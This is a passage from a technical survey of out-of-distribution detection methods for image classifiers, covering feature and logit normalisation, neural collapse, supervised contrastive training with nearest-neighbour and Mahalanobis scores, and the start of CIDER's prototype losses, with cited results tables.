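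A feature of length 10 that moves by 1 at right angles to its direction ends up with length 10.05. Normalisation removes the extra length before the loss is computed, so the loss does not reverse the growth, and the increases add up over training. These increases get smaller as the feature lengthens, because the gradient is scaled by $1/\lVert h \rVert$.

That factor can also make the gradients of short features very large. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) notes that blurred or otherwise poor-quality photographs of faces tend to have short features, so normalisation makes training concentrate on them, at some risk of unstable steps.

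Feature lengths before normalisation tend to grow during training, but this is not guaranteed in real networks. Training changes features only through the network's weights, and a weight change that helps one image can shorten the feature of another. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also counteracts the growth. Regmi and colleagues trained with weight decay, and their normalised CIFAR-10 network had an average feature length of only 0.90 on known images, compared with 6.16 for ordinary cross-entropy. The average for OOD images fell proportionally much further, from 5.43 to 0.15.

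### An easier optimisation problem

Yaras and colleagues showed that the loss has no bad local minima on the sphere and that every point where the gradient vanishes, other than the minima, is a strict saddle. At a strict saddle, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so gradient descent can escape. The theorem does not establish how quickly training reaches a minimum.

In a two-dimensional example with 100 classes, accuracy was 100% with normalisation and 49.9% without it, but cross-entropy was also higher with normalisation, at 3.84 compared with 1.63. Fixing the lengths of both features and class weights limits how far the loss can fall, however well the classes separate, so loss values from normalised and ordinary training are not comparable.

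### Earlier neural collapse and better detection

*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) tested normalisation on real networks. The 2023 version adds experiments on training for too long. Parts of that version are online as *New Research Cuts AI Training Time Without Sacrificing Accuracy* and *One Line of Code Can Make AI Models Faster and More Reliable*.

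Haas and colleagues started from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a detection method that fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class and scores a test image by its log density under the mixture of these Gaussians. DDU also limits how much each layer can stretch its input, to keep different images from ending up with the same feature. The standard recipe trains for 350 epochs (passes through the training data). They added normalisation in training and at test time, and cut training to 60 epochs for ResNet-18 and 100 for the larger ResNet-50. They trained on CIFAR-10 from 15 random starting points per setting. The table gives the mean AUROC, with that of the worst network in brackets.

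| Network and training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 350 epochs | 91.5 (87.7) | 87.5 (86.1) | 89.4 (88.1) | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 60 epochs | 91.2 (84.8) | 82.4 (79.6) | 84.1 (80.9) | 89.8 |
| ResNet-18, normalised, 60 epochs | 93.8 (92.4) | 88.1 (87.8) | 90.4 (89.8) | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, 350 epochs | 95.5 (90.3) | 87.1 (81.7) | 89.4 (88.1) | 93.9 |
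| ResNet-50, ordinary, 100 epochs | 94.4 (86.9) | 83.7 (79.4) | 88.0 (85.2) | 91.6 |
| ResNet-50, normalised, 100 epochs | 94.5 (92.7) | 89.4 (89.2) | 91.5 (91.2) | 94.1 |

The normalised networks beat the baseline trained for the full schedule on average in five of the six comparisons, with less than a third of the training. The worst normalised network beat the worst baseline network in all six. The spread also narrowed from the top, with the best ResNet-50 score on SVHN falling from 98.7% without normalisation to 95.5% with it.

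With equal training length, normalisation raised ResNet-18's AUROC by 2.6 to 6.3 points and its accuracy by 2.9 points. Some of the gain in detection may therefore come from the network learning its task faster.

Neural collapse did arrive earlier. One of the paper's measures compares the scatter within classes to the scatter between class means:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

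where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. After 60 epochs it was 2.69 for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.17 for the normalised one. By nearly every measure, 60 epochs with normalisation produced more collapse than 350 without it.

### Does the collapse cause the improvement?

Normalisation increased collapse and improved detection, but this does not show that one caused the other. In ordinary networks, AUROC rose over the whole of training as the class means approached equal spacing, with a correlation of −0.894 between AUROC and the deviation from equal spacing. Almost anything that improves during training would show a similar pattern, and the correlation disappeared between epochs 150 and 350.

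Haas and colleagues tried to change neural collapse directly. They took the 15 ordinary ResNet-18 networks at epoch 50 and trained each one further twice, once with cross-entropy and once with only the sum of the neural collapse measures as the loss. After two epochs, AUROC on SVHN had risen by 3.8 points with the collapse loss and 0.8 points with cross-entropy. The average gain with cross-entropy never exceeded 1.7 points in 20 epochs.

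This is better evidence than a correlation, but the benefit didn't last. Nearly all the networks were past their peak after five epochs of training on collapse. Within 20 epochs, the number of OOD images among the ten thousand highest scores rose by more than 500, as the features of OOD images moved into the class clusters along with those of known images. The amount of collapse in a network also didn't predict its best AUROC. The paper concludes that collapse plays a part but is neither the only mechanism nor a full explanation.

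Collapse caused by normalised cross-entropy did far less harm. When Haas and colleagues extended training from 60 to 150 epochs, only 54 more OOD images entered the top ten thousand. Training for 350 epochs lowered AUROC by a few points, even though accuracy rose slightly. They therefore recommend short training and warn that the epoch with the best validation accuracy may not be the best for detection.

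### What normalisation does to feature length

The same group's follow-up found a use for the length that normalisation throws away. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, trained with normalisation but scored each test image by the length of its feature before normalisation, treating short features as unfamiliar. A ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 97.4% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100. Without normalisation, the same score and training length gave 65.6% and 77.1%. (Their printed code takes the norm without naming a dimension, which in PyTorch returns one number for the whole batch. The score needs one per image.)

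Haas and colleagues argue that ordinary cross-entropy favours features of equal length, as part of neural collapse, so the network learns to produce similar lengths for almost any input. Normalisation makes the lengths equal automatically, so the lengths before normalisation are free to vary. The features that training moved most did end up longest, as expected when the gradient is perpendicular to the feature. It is less certain why these should be the features of familiar inputs. Haas and colleagues suggest that features common to many images receive more consistent updates, but leave the causal analysis to future work.

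They state that the method does not need neural collapse to work. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, because the DDU score with normalisation uses only a feature's direction, while the new score uses only its length. Collapse could still matter for detectors that use direction. The length score also has limits. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, normalisation raised AUROC from 65.7% to 85.4% on SVHN but lowered it from 63.5% to 62.0% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy dropped from 46.5% to 39.9%.

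Ordinary scores can also use the length if the detector computes them without normalising, as T2FNorm does. Its classifier still normalises to choose a class, but the score comes from the raw feature, so a short feature gives small logits and a nearly flat softmax. With MSP on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Regmi and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 19.7%, which rose to 48.7% when they also normalised for scoring. The supplement to *T2FNorm* (2024) reports that normalising for scoring raised FPR95 from 9.0% to 50.4% on SVHN, but only from 45.3% to 60.8% on CIFAR-100. Length seems to help most with inputs that are plainly different from the training classes. With a more similar input, such as a fox, a detector that compares only angles loses less by ignoring length.

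### Normalising the logits instead

LogitNorm moves the division one step later. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, started from the observation that once a classifier labels an image correctly, scaling up all its logits lowers the cross-entropy without changing the decision. Training therefore keeps lengthening the logit vector, for OOD images as well as known ones, and the softmax probabilities of both end up near 1. Their loss divides the logits by their own length:

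$$L_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}$$

This loss needs a small temperature. Wei and colleagues prove that it cannot fall below $\log(1 + (C-1)e^{-2/\tau})$, which is 0.797 for ten classes at $\tau = 1$. The true minimum is higher, about 1.42, because a vector of length one cannot have a 1 in one position and a −1 in the other nine. They used $\tau = 0.04$ on CIFAR-10, where the bound is practically zero.

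With MSP as the score, LogitNorm reduced average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 49.5% to 15.7% for a CIFAR-10 network and from 79.8% to 58.5% for a CIFAR-100 network. The six sets include textures, scenes and house numbers but neither CIFAR dataset, so the averages are weak evidence of how well LogitNorm detects unknown classes that closely resemble known ones.

Normalising logits is similar to normalising features. If the classification layer has no constants $b$, the LogitNorm loss doesn't depend on feature length either, and its gradient is also perpendicular to the feature. But doubling all the class weights sharpens the softmax when features are normalised, and has no effect in LogitNorm because the logits and their length both double. The LogitNorm divisor also depends on how the weights and the feature interact, which gives training another way to lower the loss.

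Regmi and colleagues found signs of this in the classification layer. After LogitNorm, the weights were small and unusually even. The positive ones averaged 0.03, compared with 0.11 after ordinary training and 0.28 after T2FNorm. As a result, many features contributed a little to every class. LogitNorm also worked poorly with some scores. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it raised average AUROC from 90.7% to 96.0% with MSP but lowered it from 91.5% to 88.9% with the energy score. T2FNorm reached 96.5% with MSP and 96.7% with the energy score.

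### Flattened dimensions and Extended LogitNorm

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced LogitNorm's trouble with other scores to the features. They computed the singular values of the feature covariance, which measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm, several were close to zero. The features varied mostly along a few directions and very little along many others.

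Some of those minor directions help detect novel inputs. In the normalised networks of Haas and colleagues, ten directions accounted for nearly all the variation among CIFAR-10 training features, but the features of SVHN images varied noticeably more along the other 502. Detection got worse when they fitted the Gaussians to the ten logits instead, which removes most of the information in those 502 directions.

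Ding and colleagues attribute the problem to LogitNorm's divisor, the length of the logit vector. They argue that this length is roughly proportional to the length of the feature, so LogitNorm in effect scales each image's loss by the feature's distance from the origin and encourages features to collapse towards the origin. The proportionality held fairly well in the networks they measured, but it is not guaranteed. With 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, a long feature perpendicular to all the class weights would give logits near zero. The argument accounts better for features near the origin than for flattened dimensions, which they show mainly by measurement.

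Their answer, Extended LogitNorm, replaces the divisor with the average distance from the feature to the decision boundaries between its predicted class $p$ and each of the others, the same distances that Liu and Qin used to detect unfamiliar inputs:

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne p} \frac{\left|(w_p - w_c)^{\top}h + (b_p - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_p - w_c \rVert}, \qquad L = -\log\frac{e^{f_y/D(h)}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c/D(h)}}$$

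Doubling the class weights and constants doubles the logits but leaves $D(h)$ unchanged. The weights can therefore set the scale, as they do with normalised features, so the loss needs no temperature.

A feature's length is zero only at the origin, but the new divisor, its average distance to the decision boundaries, is zero wherever all the logits are equal. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that region has 503 dimensions. This does not prove that the features will avoid collapsing into fewer dimensions, but their measured singular values were more evenly spread than with LogitNorm.

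On CIFAR-10, the two losses detected OOD images about equally well with MSP. The harder datasets separated them. These are average AUROCs, also with MSP:

| Training loss | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| LogitNorm | 78.5 | 81.5 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| Extended LogitNorm | 79.7 | 84.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 |

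LogitNorm and Extended LogitNorm both improved far-OOD detection considerably. On near-OOD images, LogitNorm did worse than plain cross-entropy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, while Extended LogitNorm did 0.9 points better than cross-entropy on ImageNet and 0.6 points worse on CIFAR-100. Extended LogitNorm also recovered most of the accuracy lost with LogitNorm. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with Extended LogitNorm.

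## Supervised contrastive training with a nearest-neighbour score

Cross-entropy compares each image's feature with one weight vector per class, even when the features have unit length. Supervised contrastive training drops those weight vectors and compares the features of different images with each other. A detector can then score a new image by how close its feature is to those of the training images.

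### The training pipeline

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, designed the pipeline to improve accuracy, and others later adapted it for detection. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of $N$ labelled images and make two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping, flipping and changing the colours.
2. Pass all $2N$ copies through the encoder, an ordinary network without its classification layer. A ResNet-50 gives a feature of 2,048 numbers.
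3. Pass each feature through the projection head, which typically outputs 128 numbers.
4. Divide each output by its length to get a point $z$ on the hypersphere.
5. Compare every copy with every other copy in the batch, using the SupCon loss.

For copy $i$, let $P(i)$ be the set of its positives, the other copies with the same label. They include the second copy of the same image. The loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^{\top} z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i^{\top} z_a/\tau}}$$

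and the total adds up $L_i$ over the batch. The denominator covers all the other copies, whatever their label. Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues (2023), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, split the loss into a tightness term and a contrast term:

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{z_i^{\top} z_p}{\tau} + \log \sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i^{\top} z_a/\tau}$$

The first term rewards closeness to the positives, and the second penalises closeness to anything in the batch. Their sum is smallest at a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF).

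After contrastive training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and train a linear classification layer on its features with cross-entropy. The finished classifier is the same size as an ordinary one.

### A batch of three images

Suppose a batch contains two dogs and a cat, which makes six copies, and the temperature is 0.1. Take one copy of the first dog and compare it with the other five:

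| Compared with | Cosine | Share of the denominator | Coefficient in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dog, other copy | 0.9 | 83.0% | +0.50 |
| The second dog, one copy | 0.7 | 11.2% | −0.22 |
| The second dog, other copy | 0.5 | 1.5% | −0.32 |
| The cat, one copy | 0.6 | 4.1% | +0.04 |
| The cat, other copy | 0.2 | 0.1% | +0.001 |

The loss averages $-\log$ of the three dog shares: (0.19 + 2.19 + 4.19)/3 = 2.19. The last column comes from the gradient,

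$$\nabla_{z_i} L_i = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{p \in P(i)} \left(s_{ip} - \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\right) z_p + \sum_{n \notin P(i)} s_{in}\, z_n\right]$$

where $s$ is a copy's share of the denominator and $n$ runs over the copies with other labels. A negative coefficient pulls the feature towards that copy, and a positive one pushes it away. The strongest pull is towards the dog copy that is furthest away. The other copy of the same dog is already so close that the loss pushes against it, because its share exceeds one third. The nearer cat copy gets about 55 times the push of the further one. The loss therefore concentrates on the hard cases without a separate procedure to find them.

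Moving the sum over positives inside the logarithm gives a similar-looking loss that works much worse. Khosla and colleagues measured 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet with the sum inside and 78.7% with it outside. The reason is visible in the small batch, where moving the sum inside changes the coefficients for the three dog copies to −0.036, −0.005 and −0.001, so the loss barely draws the two dogs together.

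### The Mahalanobis score

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, scored contrastive features with the Mahalanobis distance. Their SSD detector trains without labels, and SSD+ trains with a supervised contrastive loss. (The formula printed for SSD+ has the sum inside the logarithm.) For clusters with mean $\mu_m$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$, the score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_m\, (z - \mu_m)^{\top}\, \Sigma_m^{-1}\, (z - \mu_m)$$

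The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary more. If the training features have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. This matters because the directions in which CIFAR-10 features varied most were the least useful for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

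The same expression appears in the exponent of a Gaussian density, so the score ranks inputs well only if each cluster is roughly Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether the features of each class were Gaussian and rejected that assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, though, such a test will reject the assumption even if the features depart from it only slightly.

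Sehwag and colleagues got their best results by fitting a single Gaussian to all the training features together, even in SSD+. This is a strange choice for features in separate clusters, because a single Gaussian makes little use of the gaps that training opens between them. Suppose ten tight classes formed a perfect simplex ETF. Their means would vary equally in all nine directions they span, so every unit vector within those nine dimensions would be equally far from the centre under the Gaussian. A fox whose unit feature lay midway between the dog and cat means would get the same score as a dog exactly at its class mean. The detector could catch the fox only if its feature also had a component in some direction where known images hardly vary.

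### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian. They store the normalised feature of every training image, sort the stored features by distance from the test feature $z$, and use the distance to the $k$-th:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The detector is called KNN when the network was trained with cross-entropy and KNN+ when it was trained with SupCon. In the simplex ETF example, the fox midway between two classes is at a distance of 0.82 from the nearest training features, while a typical dog's distance is close to zero.

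The distance $r_k$ also gives an estimate of how densely the training features fill the neighbourhood. With $n$ stored features in $m$ dimensions, it is

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\, n\, r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding $r_k$ gives the same decisions as the Bayes-optimal rule applied to this estimate, if unfamiliar features are spread evenly over all the regions where known features are rare. A fox that lands near the dogs breaks that condition.

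Normalising the features at test time is essential. Without it, FPR95 for a SupCon network on ImageNet was 61 points higher. Known images have longer feature vectors, which can be far apart even when the angle between them is small.

**Choosing k.** Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values equal 1% of the images in a CIFAR-10 class, 40% of those in a CIFAR-100 class and nearly all of those in an ImageNet class. With a very small $k$, a few odd or mislabelled training images can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. With a $k$ larger than the class, the $k$-th neighbour must come from another class, so even a typical image from a known class gets a large distance. Averaging the distances to the nearest $k$ neighbours worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance alone.

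Storing the training features at four bytes per number takes about 100 MB for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and about 10 GB for ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet features, with $k$ reduced to 10 to match, raised average FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2% and cut the time per image from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for MSP. The Mahalanobis detector took 28 milliseconds. A single covariance matrix for 2,048 dimensions needs only 17 MB, but one for each of the 1,000 classes would need 17 GB. Each ImageNet class also has too few images, about 1,200, for its own covariance matrix to be invertible.

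### Encoder or head features

The SupCon loss acts on the output of the head, so the classes should be tightest there. Even so, Sun and colleagues got better detection from the encoder features on all four of their ImageNet test sets. They suggest that the encoder keeps more information, since its feature has 2,048 numbers and the head's output has only 128. If tightening the classes removes variation that would help identify a fox, the head's output loses the most, and the detector avoids some of that loss by using the layer before it.

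The head's output is not useless for detection. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, multiplied its largest cosine to any training image by its length before normalisation:

$$S_{\text{CSI}}(x) = \max_m \cos\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big)\, \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

This is a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$, and it predates KNN+ by two years. It is combined with the feature length, which also separates known from unfamiliar inputs after L2 normalisation.

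### CSI, Winkens and colleagues, and SSD+

CSI's main addition was to the training. Like Sohn and colleagues, Tack and colleagues added strongly changed copies of images, such as rotated ones, as negatives, so that a rotated dog could stand in for an unfamiliar input. They also trained an extra classifier to tell which change an image had undergone. At test time, the detector summed scores over the changes and averaged over random crops.

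They first tested it with a single known class and no labels. Average AUROC rose from 90.1% for the best earlier method to 94.3% on CIFAR-10, from 79.8% to 89.6% on the broad categories of CIFAR-100, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. The version with labels uses SupCon and treats each combination of class and change as its own class. This version needs a lot of computation, and Sun and colleagues estimate that it would take three months on eight graphics cards for ImageNet.

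Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept cross-entropy and added an unsupervised contrastive loss to it, then scored the features with the Mahalanobis distance. The weight of the added loss needs tuning, which Sehwag and colleagues wanted to avoid by putting the labels into the contrastive loss itself. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 500 epochs, with a batch size of 512 and a temperature of 0.5, and gave their cross-entropy baseline the same training budget. They compared the following AUROCs, in which the figures for Winkens and colleagues come from a network four times as wide:

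| Method | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 89.8 | 95.9 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 90.5 | 99.4 | 55.3 | 94.5 |
| Winkens and colleagues | 92.9 | 99.5 | 78.3 | 95.6 |
| SSD+, Mahalanobis | 93.4 | 99.9 | 72.1 | 98.2 |

Sehwag and colleagues list 78.3 for SSD+ in the third column and an average of 92.4, ahead of Winkens and colleagues' 91.6. But the 78.3 comes from a softmax classifier trained on top of the features, and the average is 90.9 with the Mahalanobis distance throughout. On the hardest pair, SupCon recovered much of the performance lost by using the Mahalanobis distance, but the best result was only 0.3 points above plain MSP on a cross-entropy network.

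### What KNN+ gained from the loss and from the score

Sun and colleagues tested both scores on both kinds of network, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the score from that of the training. These are average FPR95s on OOD sets that mostly differ plainly from the known classes:

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 37.9 | 87.4 |
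| Cross-entropy | KNN | 29.2 | 54.7 |
| SupCon | Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 16.5 | 63.2 |
| SupCon | KNN (KNN+) | 11.1 | 38.5 |

On CIFAR-10, switching to SupCon lowered FPR95 by 18 to 21 points and switching to KNN by 5 to 9. On ImageNet the score mattered more, with a reduction of 25 to 33 points compared with 16 to 24 for the training. Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Mahalanobis distance there to the larger number of classes and the more complex data, which make a Gaussian for each class a worse fit. (They describe SSD+ as using one Gaussian per class, unlike the single Gaussian that Sehwag and colleagues recommend.)

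KNN does not always perform best. On CIFAR-100, SSD+ had an average FPR95 of 51.4% over five OOD sets, compared with 58.4% for KNN+, according to results collected by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*.

The rows for SupCon and cross-entropy also differ in more than the loss. Sun and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network for 500 epochs with SupCon and 100 with cross-entropy. Since SupCon uses two copies of each image, its network processed about ten times as many images. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 reached 75.1% accuracy with cross-entropy and 79.1% with SupCon. Khosla and colleagues got 78.2% from a well-tuned cross-entropy ResNet-50 and 78.7% from SupCon, so most of the 4-point difference in Sun and colleagues' results is not due to the loss. Some of the difference in detection may also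 have other causes.

### Comparisons with equal training

The cleanest comparison comes from Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with cross-entropy, with SupCon, and with an unsupervised contrastive loss. The batch size, optimiser and image alterations were the same, and they report results over eight repeats. They used the Mahalanobis distance and a kernel density estimate (KDE), which adds up the closeness of the test feature to all training features and is a near relative of KNN. AUROC was as follows:

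| Known vs unfamiliar | Cross-entropy, KDE | SupCon, KDE | Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | SupCon, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 95.0 | 96.2 | 89.1 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 85.3 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 81.8 |

With the better score for each loss, SupCon gained 1.2 to 1.9 points on three of these pairs and lost 3.0 on the fourth. Across all 16 dataset pairs tested, SupCon had the higher AUROC in 14 with the Mahalanobis distance but in only 5 with KDE. Much of the apparent benefit of SupCon therefore depends on which score a study uses. These networks had no separate projection head, so the detector scored the same 128 numbers that the loss acted on. SupCon might have done better with encoder features.

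The unsupervised features help explain why the choice of score matters so much. With KDE, they reached only 57.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to chance, as expected if training images cover the whole sphere. With the Mahalanobis distance, the same features reached 90.8%. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore be detected even without gaps between classes, using directions in which known images hardly vary.

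Contrastive training helps least on near-OOD inputs. Feng and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and tested them with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Replacing cross-entropy with SupCon raised AUROC from 61.9% to 68.0% for the Mahalanobis distance but lowered it from 76.9% to 70.1% for KNN, so the best result came from KNN on cross-entropy features. Seifi and colleagues added a term to SupCon that pulls encoder features towards learned class prototypes. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average FPR95 of 14.5% over ten OOD sets, compared with 23.0% for cross-entropy. The largest improvement was on handwritten digits, where FPR95 fell from 30.9% to 1.6%, but on CIFAR-100 images it rose slightly, from 40.7% to 41.0%.

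In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on narrower datasets, each containing one kind of image, such as satellite photographs, tissue slides or playing cards, and held back a third of the classes as unknowns. With KNN, SupCon had an average AUROC of 78.0% on the held-back classes, compared with 76.1% for cross-entropy. On entirely different images, such as handwritten digits, SupCon was worse, at 87.8% compared with 91.1%. The comparison favours cross-entropy, because its network started from ImageNet weights and the SupCon network started from scratch. The results still show that tight classes do not guarantee the detection of inputs that a person would easily recognise as different. Learning to tell tissue slides apart does not require a classifier to represent what distinguishes them from other kinds of image.

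### Signs of a bad training run

The SupCon loss is a poor measure of training progress. It cannot fall below $\log |P(i)|$, because all the positives appear in the denominator. This minimum is 1.1 with three positives and 4.6 with a hundred, so losses from different batch sizes are not comparable. It is more informative to track the number of positives, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features, and the typical cosine similarities within and between classes.

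**Too few positives.** With balanced classes and randomly drawn batches, each copy has on average $1 + 2(N-1)/C$ positives:

| Training set | Batch size | Positives per copy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 103 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 11 |
| ImageNet | 1,024 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 6,144 | 13 |

With a batch of 256 on ImageNet, about three quarters of the images have no other image of their class in the batch. Their only positive is their own second copy, so nothing pulls them towards the rest of their class. Khosla and colleagues limited the number of positives in an otherwise unchanged ImageNet run. Accuracy was 69.3% with one positive, 76.6% with three, 78.0% with five and 78.5% with no limit. The effect on detection could be different. Sun and colleagues' ImageNet network averaged only three positives and still detected novel inputs well after 700 epochs. When a large batch doesn't fit in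 memory, storing features from earlier batches can replace it. Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1% accuracy with a batch of 256 and 8,192 stored features.

**Too many positives.** Adding positives also weakens the push from each hard negative. Suppose the anchor is a dog and the temperature is 0.1. A cat with a cosine similarity of 0.6 makes up 4.7% of the loss's denominator alongside one other dog at 0.9, but only 0.05% alongside a hundred such dogs. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) derives this effect from the gradient. The effect becomes serious when there are only two classes and one is rare, because nearly every other image in the batch is then a positive for an image of the common class. In that setting, *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) found that SupCon features collapsed and that larger batches worsened the problem, although larger batches are usually recommended.

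**A badly set temperature.** The temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest copies. In the batch of three images, the nearer cat copy gets 55 times the push of the further one at a temperature of 0.1, but only 2.2 times at 0.5. At 0.01, practically the whole denominator comes from the single closest copy. Sehwag and colleagues varied the temperature for their unsupervised loss, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones:

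| Temperature | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| 0.1 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 |

Accuracy and detection fell together, so validation accuracy is enough to identify a temperature that is far too low, without any OOD data. For SupCon on ImageNet, Khosla and colleagues found the best accuracy at 0.1, which Sun and colleagues also used for KNN+. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, a very high temperature reduced the collapse when the imbalance was moderate, but accuracy was 19% lower than with a modified loss.

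## CIDER: drawing samples to prototypes and pushing prototypes apart

SupCon compares individual images and has no term for the distance between classes, so classes move apart only as a side effect of pushing their images apart. On CIFAR-10, the class prototypes of a SupCon network ended up 75.5 degrees apart on average, although ten prototypes can all be 96.4 degrees apart. CIDER, proposed by Ming and colleagues, optimizes this spacing directly. It gives each class an explicit prototype. One loss draws images towards the prototype of their class, and a second pushes the prototypes away from each other.

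### The von Mises-Fisher model of a class

The first loss comes from a probability model of where the features of a class lie. An ordinary Gaussian is awkward for unit vectors, because it also gives probability to points off the sphere. The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution is its counterpart on the hypersphere:

$$p(z \mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_c^{\top} z}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\kappa \ge 0$ is the concentration. The density peaks at the prototype and falls as the angle from it grows, more steeply for larger $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ the density is the same everywhere on the sphere. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ only makes the total probability equal 1.

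The model assumes that each class has a single centre and that its samples scatter equally in every direction around it. If dogs vary more in coat than in muzzle, the vMF distribution cannot represent the difference, but a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can. Some later methods relax the single-centre assumption. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) keeps the vMF model but lets the number of prototypes vary from class to class.

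Now suppose that all classes are equally common and share one value of $\kappa$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a feature belongs to class $c$:

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_c^{\top} z}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_j^{\top} z}} = \frac{e^{\mu_c^{\top} z/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\mu_j^{\top} z/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

The awkward factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ cancels, which it would not do if each class had its own concentration. Maximum likelihood then means choosing the network weights that make the correct labels of all $N$ training images as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm of that product and dividing by $N$ gives the compactness loss:

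$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{z_i^{\top}\mu_{c(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_i^{\top}\mu_j/\tau}}$$

where $c(i)$ is the class of image $i$. This is cross-entropy on cosines, the loss that face-recognition networks use after normalising both features and class weights. The difference is that the prototypes are averages of features, not weights learned by gradient descent.

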